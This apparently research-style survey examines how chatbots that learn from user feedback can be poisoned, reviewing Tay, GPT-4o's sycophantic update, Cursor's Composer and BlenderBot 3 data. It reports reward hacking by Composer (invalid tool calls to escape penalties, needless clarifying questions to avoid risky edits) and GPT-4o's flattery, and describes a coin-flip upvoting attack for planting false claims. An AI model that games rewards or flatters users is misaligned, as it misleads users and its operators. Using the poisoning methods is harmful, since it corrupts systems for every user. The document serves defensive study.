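# Protecting a chatbot that learns from its users against deliberate manipulation

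## How a deployed chatbot learns from its users and how they can misuse it

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's weights, billions of stored numbers, determine how probable each next token is, and training adjusts them. A chatbot's operator, the company or group that runs it, trains the model before release and can then either leave the weights alone or keep adjusting them based on what users do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out.

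A learning loop is the cycle in which an operator collects data from the users of a released system, updates the system on that data and releases it again. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta put on a public website, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued for learning from users on the grounds that paid annotation does not scale and may not reflect what the public wants. They also warned that some members of the public are hostile, citing Microsoft's Tay as an example. Such people can poison the system, which means deliberately supplying data so that a system that trains on it or stores it behaves as they want. We measure the harm against the operator's stated values, meaning its published or written account of how the system should behave, such as a constitution, a model specification or a content policy.

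A chatbot can learn from its users by imitating what they write, by using their ratings, by using their reactions in conversation, and by saving notes. These channels differ in what a user can control, what the operator can check, how quickly a change takes effect, and whom it affects.

### Imitation

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn from its users is to treat their messages as examples of good conversation. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" for small talk that does this. The researchers began with about 131,000 examples from chats between pairs of paid volunteers. As the bot then talked with people, it estimated at every turn how satisfied its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the program saved the person's next message as a good reply in that context. If it was below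 0.5, the bot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer, which the model learned to predict in a later round of training. The researchers gathered 60,000 examples of each kind, and both kinds improved the bot's conversation.

Nobody inspected or cleaned the corrections. The method assumes that what people type in reply is informative, which was true for cooperative strangers. But users write the text that the next version learns from, and they also supply most of the evidence for the satisfaction estimate, which relies on messages such as "What are you talking about?" to detect a bad turn. A user who sounds content can therefore get almost anything saved. The 2019 bot limited the damage by picking its replies from a fixed list of 127,712 sentences from the original human chats. A hostile sentence could change how the bot ranked those replies, but the bot could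 not repeat it word for word. A model that composes its own text lacks this protection.

The operator can set the satisfaction threshold, filter the saved messages and choose when to retrain the chatbot. Its behaviour stays the same until the next retraining, which changes it for all users at once. Shuster and colleagues point out that imitating users suits conversations in which both sides play the same role, but fails when people use the system as an assistant, because they do not want it to answer them like a person giving orders.

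### Ratings and preference tuning

To learn from its users, an assistant needs judgments of its answers, which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect. A user decides what to ask and how to vote, while the model writes the answer. The operator decides which votes to keep, how much they weigh beside other signals and when to retrain. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain in successive large batches, never live, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its model GPT-4o in roughly a year. A vote can thus take weeks or months to affect the model, and it then affects every user of the new version. Even if a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation when that user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

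Preference tuning is the step that turns votes into new weights: it makes answers that people rated well more likely and answers that people rated badly less likely. One route goes through a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is. The operator has the chatbot write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights towards the high scorers. The other route skips the separate model and works directly on a single quantity, the log-ratio:

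log-ratio of an answer = log ( its probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the reference model )

The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the chatbot before this round of tuning. If the reference model produces an answer once in a thousand tries and the current model produces it once in a hundred, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. The log-ratio is positive when tuning has made an answer more likely and negative when tuning has made it less likely.

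Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Their method, DPO, minimises

−log σ( β × [ log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a positive setting that the operator chooses. Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios, and it leans hardest on the pairs that the current model still ranks the wrong way round.

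Users usually give a thumbs up or down to a single answer, with no second answer for comparison. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that handles such votes by comparing an answer's log-ratio with a reference point, an estimate of how far the current model has moved from the reference model overall. Training pushes the log-ratio above that point for an upvoted answer and below it for a downvoted one. If a crude change raises the log-ratio of a liked answer but shifts everything else as well, the reference point also rises and cancels the gain, so the method favours changes specific to what people liked.

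DPO and KTO treat false labels differently. When a few votes contradict most of the data, DPO gives those contrary pairs growing weight, because the model ranks them in the opposite order to their labels. KTO gives an example less weight as its log-ratio becomes extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a partial protection against mislabelled data, although it also means that KTO sometimes ignores correct examples that are hard to learn. The protection is absent at the start of a round, when the current and reference models are identical, every log-ratio is zero, and a false vote counts as much as an honest one. The false vote loses weight only if honest votes on related questions move the model in the opposite direction.

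Both methods pull the model towards the reference model, with a strength set by β. Without this pull, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, a model can stray into text where the learned scores are meaningless, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A determined group of voters can move the model despite the pull. It follows from Ethayarajh and colleagues' analysis of contradictory preferences that if a share p of the votes favours answer A over answer B, fully trained DPO multiplies the reference model's odds for A over B by (p ÷ (1 − p)) to the power 1/β. If an attacker casts 60 per cent of the votes on an obscure question, the odds for the attacker's answer rise by half with β at 1, and about 58-fold with β at 0.1, a common choice. Real training usually stops well short of that limit. The pull restrains all movement away from the reference model, whether good or bad. If the operator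 takes each new release as the reference for the next round, the pull is towards the latest release, including whatever that release has already learned.

### Reactions as rewards

Users who never press a feedback button still reveal what they think of an answer when they complain, rephrase the question, keep an edit or say thanks. Several recent systems convert such reactions into training signals. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), described in the paper as a way to train an agent by talking to it, shows the full mechanism.

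In that system, the model runs on a central server, and the system treats each new user message as evidence about the previous answer. A second model, the judge, evaluates the answer and the message several times, returning +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority result becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt, calculates how probable each token of the answer would have been with the hint included, and trains the model towards those probabilities. The system runs a training step after every 16 samples.

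Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. It took 15 sessions on average for the model to meet a user's wishes from its first reply when each user had a separate model, and about 10 when all three shared one. This suggests that what the shared model learned from one user also changed how it responded to the others. All three users were honest, so the experiment showed how quickly the model learned from users but did not test how it would respond to a dishonest one.

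In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on its conversations with users, without a judge. They add the user's next message to the model's prompt and recompute the probability of each token in its previous answer. Training then reinforces the tokens that became more likely and penalises those that became less likely. In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model answers in a full sentence, the user complains, and training penalises the surplus words. After training on 14,000 logged conversations from real users, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark they tried.

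Users of this channel can do more than vote, because the wording of a complaint shapes the correction. The operator controls the judge, if there is one, the size of each update, and whether users share one model or each have a personal one. Changes can arrive within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they release a new version of the coding model Composer as often as every five hours, which leaves far less time for anyone to look at the data than retraining every few months.

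### Persistent memory

A chatbot can also change without any training, through persistent memory, which is text that the system saves from past interactions and later places in the model's prompt. BlenderBot 3 summarises a user's latest message as a short note ("I have a black cat") or marks it as not worth saving. On later turns, it decides whether to consult its saved notes and, if so, picks one to use in writing its reply.

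Users influence the notes through what they say. The operator decides what the system may save and when it retrieves it, and can also give users controls. OpenAI says, for example, that a temporary chat in ChatGPT neither creates nor updates memories. A note takes effect as soon as the system retrieves it. If every account has its own store, the note affects only that account, but a note in a shared store can affect anyone who draws on it. Memory is easier to defend than weights in one respect, because an operator can read and delete a suspicious note but cannot do the same with a change spread across billions of weights.

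### Why approval can diverge from stated values

A rating records whether a person liked an answer, given what that person knew and wanted at the time. OpenAI says it bases its reward signals on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave), and on whether users like them. An answer can meet some of these criteria and not others. For instance, the Model Spec discourages flattery, but OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

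A learning loop can move a system away from its stated values without an attacker, just because users are polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. One version of the judge took thanks at face value, even from users who were politely giving up, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training. A later version read reactions correctly, but on a customer-service test 80 per cent of the training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done the job, so reading their reactions better could not help. Across 97 runs on a shopping task, models trained on a higher share of failures tended to perform worse in the end (a rank correlation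 of −0.81 between the share of failures and final performance). The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate for commercial products.

Other users knowingly approve answers because they like them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments in 7,883 of them. Typically, the user asked for a moral verdict on a partner, a colleague or a quarrel, the assistant gave one confidently, and the user accepted it with little resistance. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this kind of potential at a higher rate than the baseline. An operator who trained on those votes would teach the chatbot to give such verdicts.

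A deliberate attacker has different intentions from a polite or delighted customer, but their feedback often looks the same in the training data. Any of the three can upvote the same bad answer. Removing hostile accounts only addresses the attacker. Checking the answer against the stated values could catch the problem in all three cases, if the checker can judge the answer better than the user did.

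### What an attacker can do

A threat model sets out what an attacker controls, knows and wants. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful one for ratings. Its attacker is an ordinary user who chooses prompts and votes but cannot write the model's answers. Earlier work on poisoned ratings mostly assumed an attacker who controlled both the prompt and the answer, which is closer to the access a corrupt contractor would have than to a customer's.

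A vote can only strengthen something the model has already produced, so an attacker must first get the model to produce the false statement. Hillel and colleagues do this by asking the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears. According to them, a useful prompt should resemble the question that later users will ask, so that what the model learns carries over. It should also produce the false answer fairly often, but not every time, because training can do little to raise the probability of an answer that is already certain.

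The number of accounts one person controls limits how much hostile data they can supply. The poisoning rate is the hostile share of the learning data, and the poison count is the number of hostile items. In Hillel and colleagues' standard set-up, 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile, a rate of 10 per cent. A large service could have the same count at a tiny rate, so a defence that relies on honest users outnumbering the attacker may not work if the attack's success depends on the count.

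Some attackers know almost nothing about the defence, while others know it in detail. The coin-flip attacker needs to know only that the operator trains on votes. An adaptive attacker knows how the operator filters data and changes tactics to get past the filter, for example by voting honestly for months to build up a good record. A filter that stops the coin-flip attacker may do little against an adaptive one.

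Some attacks are easier to detect than others. An attacker who tries to make the chatbot ruder or less accurate in general has to compete with honest feedback on every topic, and the change tends to show up in ordinary quality tests. A single false claim can meet less opposing feedback and be harder to detect, because few honest users may ever ask about the subject and a broad test may contain no question on it. Hillel and colleagues tried to plant an imaginary animal, false financial news and a habit of writing code that skips a security check. A backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen word or topic is present, is harder still to find. A tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong.

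These attacks all differ from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules within a conversation. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. Poisoned training data keeps working after the attacker has left, and it may affect users who typed nothing unusual. A poisoned memory also outlasts the conversation, though it doesn't change the weights. A user can combine a jailbreak with poisoning by getting the model to give a forbidden answer and then upvoting it. Whether that answer has a lasting effect on the model depends on what the operator does with the vote.

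## What happened when public systems learned from their users

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted many racist and sexist messages. Much of what Tay posted required no learning, although it became the standard example of users poisoning a system that learns from them. Two later cases give clearer evidence about learning because the operators described what they trained on, though neither reported an attack. OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described how it keeps retraining its coding model Composer on users' reactions.

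### Tay

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to pick up more language from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft had some reason for confidence. Its similar bot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China, and the company's later apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), mentions "a lot of filtering", user studies with diverse groups and stress tests before the launch.

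Within hours, Twitter users discovered that Tay would post whatever text they dictated after the words "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) dates the discovery to about 16:50 and the first instructions on the message board 4chan to 16:55. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one exchange in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark from Tay, and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then tried "repeat after me". Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity and similar content, so whatever blocked the direct approach seems not to have covered dictated text.

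Dictation of this kind is closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning, because it needs only a bot that copies text and doesn't affect what the bot tells the next user. It is harder to tell whether the trolls (users who deliberately supply bad messages or false labels) also taught Tay anything.

In *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that in many of the worst, Tay was repeating what users had told it to say. Tay also wrote offensive tweets without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this tweet as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Exploring Possibility Space makes the stronger claim that dictated phrases entered Tay's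 language system, which could then reuse and recombine them. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, give a similar account and add that Tay had no filter to select what it learned from, but they rely on press reports.

*Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the blog flyingpenguin, disagreed after a review of tens of thousands of the tweets. In its analysis, users had dictated nearly every offensive tweet with a "repeat after me" command, then taken screenshots of only the last line to make it look spontaneous. The post blamed Microsoft's poor testing and cited Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University who had traced the command to rules from ALICE or a similar open-source chatbot library. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond took a position between the two in MIT Technology Review's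 *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot*. He accepted that Tay put users' text into its later replies and tweets, but he hesitated to call this learning because Tay was recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words.

The unprompted tweets prove that Tay did more than repeat what users dictated, but not that trolls taught it to write them. The sentence about Gervais could have come from the data Microsoft gathered before release, from something another user typed that day, or from a chance combination of the two. Only Microsoft could have distinguished between these explanations, by putting the same questions to Tay as it was at launch and as it was 12 hours later. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", which looks more like a program echoing different people than one moving steadily in one direction.

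Microsoft's statements leave it unclear whether learning caused Tay's offensive replies. The company told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but in a statement that DW quoted, it described an effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" and did not mention learning. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and admitted a "critical oversight", but identified neither the vulnerability nor the oversight. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, did not elaborate on the oversight, as Vanian noted in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). The company never published the details of Tay's training, and five years later it had not released the learning algorithm, according to *Modelling a socialised chatbot using trust development in children* (Bridge, Raper and colleagues, 2021).

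Later accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, part of a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, classifies Tay as a case of poisoned training data but cites only the apology, which does not mention training data. A later security guide, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, also calls the attack an early example of data poisoning. Microsoft may know this from its own records, but outsiders cannot check it. The number of offensive tweets is also uncertain. Bridge and colleagues write that Tay sent about 93,000 racist and sexist tweets, but the similar figures from The Verge and IEEE Spectrum cover everything Tay posted, and neither outlet counted the offensive tweets separately.

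Tay posted in public, so people could notice the failure without special monitoring. Microsoft took the bot offline after about 16 hours, deleted many of the tweets, and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Rivas and colleagues report that a week later, Microsoft staff accidentally put the bot back online during testing, and Tay posted the same sentence over and over. Microsoft's next bot, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion.

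The right remedy is uncertain because the cause is uncertain. Hammond listed the fixes people were proposing at the time: a list of forbidden terms, a rule against learning from a single user, a ban on using newly learned material in public posts, and a human moderator. A rule about learning would not have stopped users from dictating tweets with the "repeat after me" command. Removing that command would have stopped almost all of the offensive tweets if flyingpenguin is right, but trolls could still have taught Tay through ordinary conversation if IEEE Spectrum is right.

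### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o by training it with an added reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

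Adding a new signal can change which answer wins without altering the old signal. Suppose the total reward for an answer is its primary score plus w times its approval score, where both scores run from 0 to 1 and w is the weight on approval. (OpenAI has not published its formula, so the numbers here are invented.) A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. With w at 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00, even though the candid answer's primary score is still 0.2 higher.

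The same arithmetic limits an attacker. The two answers differ by 0.2 on the primary signal, and votes can separate them by at most 1 on approval, so no voting campaign could reverse their order if w is below 0.2. But when the primary signal scores two answers the same, for example on an obscure factual claim that it cannot check, votes decide the order even if w is small.

After the update, GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This style was unpopular, and it also departed from OpenAI's stated values, because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

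Some OpenAI employees had noticed a problem before the release, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for The New York Times. Engineers had created many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of other users. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

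OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning. According to the company, some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, some were more worried about tone and style, and their hands-on checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI's release evaluations also had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company weighed the testers' impressions against good evaluation scores and favourable A/B results, and chose to release the update.

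OpenAI gave the A/B results too much weight. Its A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the update had also added as a training signal. If training teaches a model to win votes by flattery, a test that counts votes will record an improvement. The Model Behavior team's judgment was more independent because its members compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted from it.

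OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later changed its release process.

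OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the previous version, GG, among them. The company did not want to go back further than GG, because it would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An operator that notices drift only after several releases must choose between keeping the harmful changes and losing the useful ones, because both have accumulated in the same weights.

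How much the votes contributed is less certain than many retellings suggest. Shortly after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's longer account said more cautiously that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, that several changes may have combined, and that saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not publish the number of votes, their weight in training, or a comparison in which it removed one change at a time.

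The harm to users is also hard to attribute to the April version. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But the article does not link these cases to the April version, which was in general use for only a few days.

Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions an attacker, and OpenAI's explanation does not require one. The training process, as designed, reinforced answers that users approved of, even though the company's written rules discourage them. These were ordinary users, so a filter for hostile accounts would have had nothing to remove.

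### Composer

Cursor leaves far less time between releases of its model, Composer. In what it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning, or training by reward), it collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues value the speed because the feedback comes from the model they are training, or a nearly identical one. With older data, they say, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

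In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't report the number of users or a margin of error. The test also has some of the weakness of OpenAI's, because kept edits and dissatisfied messages measure users' reactions. A kept edit is still better evidence than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes.

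Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands a coding model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training made valid attempts less likely when they failed but never discouraged invalid calls, so invalid calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

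The second involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

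Jackson and colleagues draw an encouraging conclusion from these episodes. They argue that when a model cheats in simulated training, it gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is misleading. Real users who are trying to get things done are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a "bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

The two episodes support only part of this argument. Users may well have disliked both the broken calls and the needless questions, but their dislike did not correct the model by itself, because the reward failed to count it. For the questions, an employee had to watch the editing rate and recognise what its decline meant. Jackson and colleagues also make their argument conditional, saying that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". GPT-4o shows what happens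 when the reward captures what users like in the moment and the operator wants something else.

The argument is even weaker if some users want the system to fail. Such a user could complain about correct code, discard good edits, or keep flawed ones in a throwaway project that nobody will run. If kept edits feed into the reward, as Cursor's choice of measurements suggests, the flawed code would be rewarded. Honest complaints can help engineers find faults in the reward, but a hostile user's complaint looks the same and can send them looking for a fault that doesn't exist, or train the model to create one. The evaluations before each release might catch a general decline in coding ability, but they could easily miss a habit of skipping one security check in one kind of program.

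Cursor's scale offers some protection. The reward is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress, so a handful of accounts would supply a tiny share of the data. That is little help against an attack whose success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Because the training cycle is short, hostile feedback can affect the released model on the same day, but so can honest feedback from users who encounter the result.

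Two of Cursor's plans could reduce the protection. The company expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, so each false report would have more influence. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations. A single dishonest employee would supply a larger share of the data for such a version, although any damage might stay inside that organisation.

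In their post, Jackson and colleagues do not discuss hostile users or say whether Cursor limits the influence of a single account, checks feedback for coordination, or has ever had to withdraw a version because of what users taught it.

### What can be learned from case reports

One well-described failure is enough to prove that this kind of failure can happen. OpenAI had written values, expert testers and various evaluations, and it still released a model that training on users' approval had helped make worse. Cursor's model found gaps in its reward that the designers had not noticed. The Tay case is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests, but it shows that strangers can organise to exploit a weakness within minutes of finding it.

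These cases don't give a failure rate, because operators rarely report how many updates caused no trouble. At its fastest, Composer goes through more versions in two days than GPT-4o's five major updates in about a year, yet Cursor describes only two reward hacks and does not say how many versions it rejected. Operators also choose what to disclose. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had been uneasy, but it was employees who told reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

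Case reports are also biased towards visible failures. Tay's tweets were public and shocking, and GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of users. If someone had quietly taught a chatbot a single false claim, the operator might never have noticed. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

We also can't learn from a case report which safeguard would have worked. We do not know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so we can't conclude from GPT-4o that operators should always listen to uneasy testers. A sycophancy test might have flagged HH, but OpenAI might have released it anyway, as it did after its own staff objected. To answer such questions, researchers need experiments that train the same model on the same feedback with and without a given safeguard. Estimating how many users are hostile requires data from a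 public system, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3.

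## How hostile and how reliable real users are

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and asked its users, all adults in the United States, for permission to publish their conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations from between the launch and mid-November. They report separately on how people talked to the chatbot and how they voted on its replies.

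### Hostile conversations

Xu and colleagues classed 60,128 of the conversations, or 26 per cent, as adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier, a program that Meta ran alongside the chatbot to detect offensive messages, flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. They call this a "relatively arbitrary split" and give results for lower cut-offs in an appendix. At 2 per cent, 94,513 conversations (42 per cent) count as adversarial, and at 1 per cent, 106,908 (47 per cent) do.

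The cut-offs also affect short and long conversations differently. One flag is enough to pass the 5 per cent cut-off in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, and the 1 per cent cut-off in one of fewer than 100. The lowest cut-off therefore includes almost every conversation with a flag, even a long, friendly one in which somebody swore once. At that cut-off, adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages and the rest averaged 16.

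The flags are only roughly accurate. On labelled messages from BlenderBot 3, the classifier scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed offences and false alarms, compared with 80 to 94 on four older test sets. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, leaving the hard cases.

To check the classifier, three paid crowdworkers judged each of about 13,000 messages, and the majority verdict counted. They rated 75 per cent of users' messages as good in standard conversations but only 46 per cent in adversarial ones, where they found 23 per cent inappropriate and said that another 14 per cent ignored what the bot had just written. The split therefore separates two kinds of conversation, though only crudely. Lowering the cut-off to 1 per cent raises the share of good messages in the adversarial group to 55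 per cent, because the group then includes milder conversations.

Across all conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 66 per cent of what users wrote and 83 per cent of what the bot wrote, so a bot that learned by imitating its users would often have copied something worse than its own replies. Removing the hostile conversations would help, but a quarter of users' messages in the standard ones were also bad.

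The 26 per cent figure also reflects the circumstances of the launch. The small group of users Meta recruited through advertisements before the release were much less hostile. After press coverage began, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. A coding assistant or a bank's help desk would attract different people with different aims. Xu and colleagues write that about 30 per cent of participants were adversarial or toxic, but they counted conversations, and one person can hold many.

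### What a button press was worth

Users could give any bot message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. Almost a third of users did so at least once, but only about 4 per cent of the bot's messages received a rating, split roughly evenly between up and down. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of the rated and unrated messages:

| What the user pressed | Number of bot messages | Judged good: all conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
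|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

A thumbs-up adds little information, because most messages were good anyway. It lowers the chance that a message is bad from 17.5 to 10.3 per cent, a drop of about two-fifths. In adversarial conversations the drop is less than one-fifth.

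A thumbs-down is more informative, but crowdworkers often disagreed with it. Messages that users marked as off topic or inappropriate were at least three times as likely to be bad as unrated ones. But across all four reasons, weighted by how often users chose them, crowdworkers considered 49 per cent of disliked messages good, so an operator who trained against every thumbs-down would discourage good replies about half the time. The menu of reasons reduces this problem because an operator can trust "off topic" more than "other".

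The "inappropriate" button is the most relevant to an operator's stated values, and crowdworkers disagreed with users' reports 46 per cent of the time. The disputed reports weren't necessarily malicious, since a remark can offend one person and seem harmless to three strangers. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement over dislikes to the general difficulty of judging conversation.

A more serious weakness is that people rarely pressed the report button. Crowdworkers judged 0.59 per cent of the bot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4 per cent in adversarial ones, but users reported about 0.1 per cent in both. Even if every report had been correct, users would have caught about one in six inappropriate messages in standard conversations and one in 23 in adversarial ones. Someone who has goaded a bot into saying something offensive has little reason to report it.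 An operator therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that the bot is behaving well.

The votes were still less contaminated than the text. Adversarial conversations contained 29 per cent of the bot's messages but only about 19 per cent of the likes, and crowdworkers agreed with four-fifths of those likes. Xu and colleagues infer that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine. A person who insults a chatbot may still vote honestly on its answers, so throwing out all the votes from rude users would lose good data.

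Labels from paid crowdworkers were more useful per item than ratings from users. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels matched unanimous crowdworker verdicts 89 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for one trained on 94,428 user ratings. The test favours the paid labels because crowdworkers also supplied the verdicts. Meta used both kinds of data to train the successor, BlenderBot 3x.

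Crowdworkers can judge whether a reply makes sense, but they can't see what happens to the user afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on how users' own ratings relate to these effects, based on more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The share of thumbs-up votes was above the baseline when the transcript suggested that a user had come to believe something false, but much lower than the baseline when it suggested that the user had acted on the assistant's advice and come to regret it. Votes seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. People who vote differ from people who don't, so neither result describes Claude's users in general.

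Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. About 0.1 per cent of replies receive one, often at the end of a friendly conversation. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This suggests that hearts track enjoyment, but it isn't evidence that the replies were true or safe. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but don't say how often it is.

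### Feedback in public chat logs

Most users never press a feedback button, so several research teams have looked for feedback in what people type next. Their main source is *WildChat*, a log of about a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to OpenAI's models, with no account needed, in return for permission to publish the conversations.

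Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains differ enormously:

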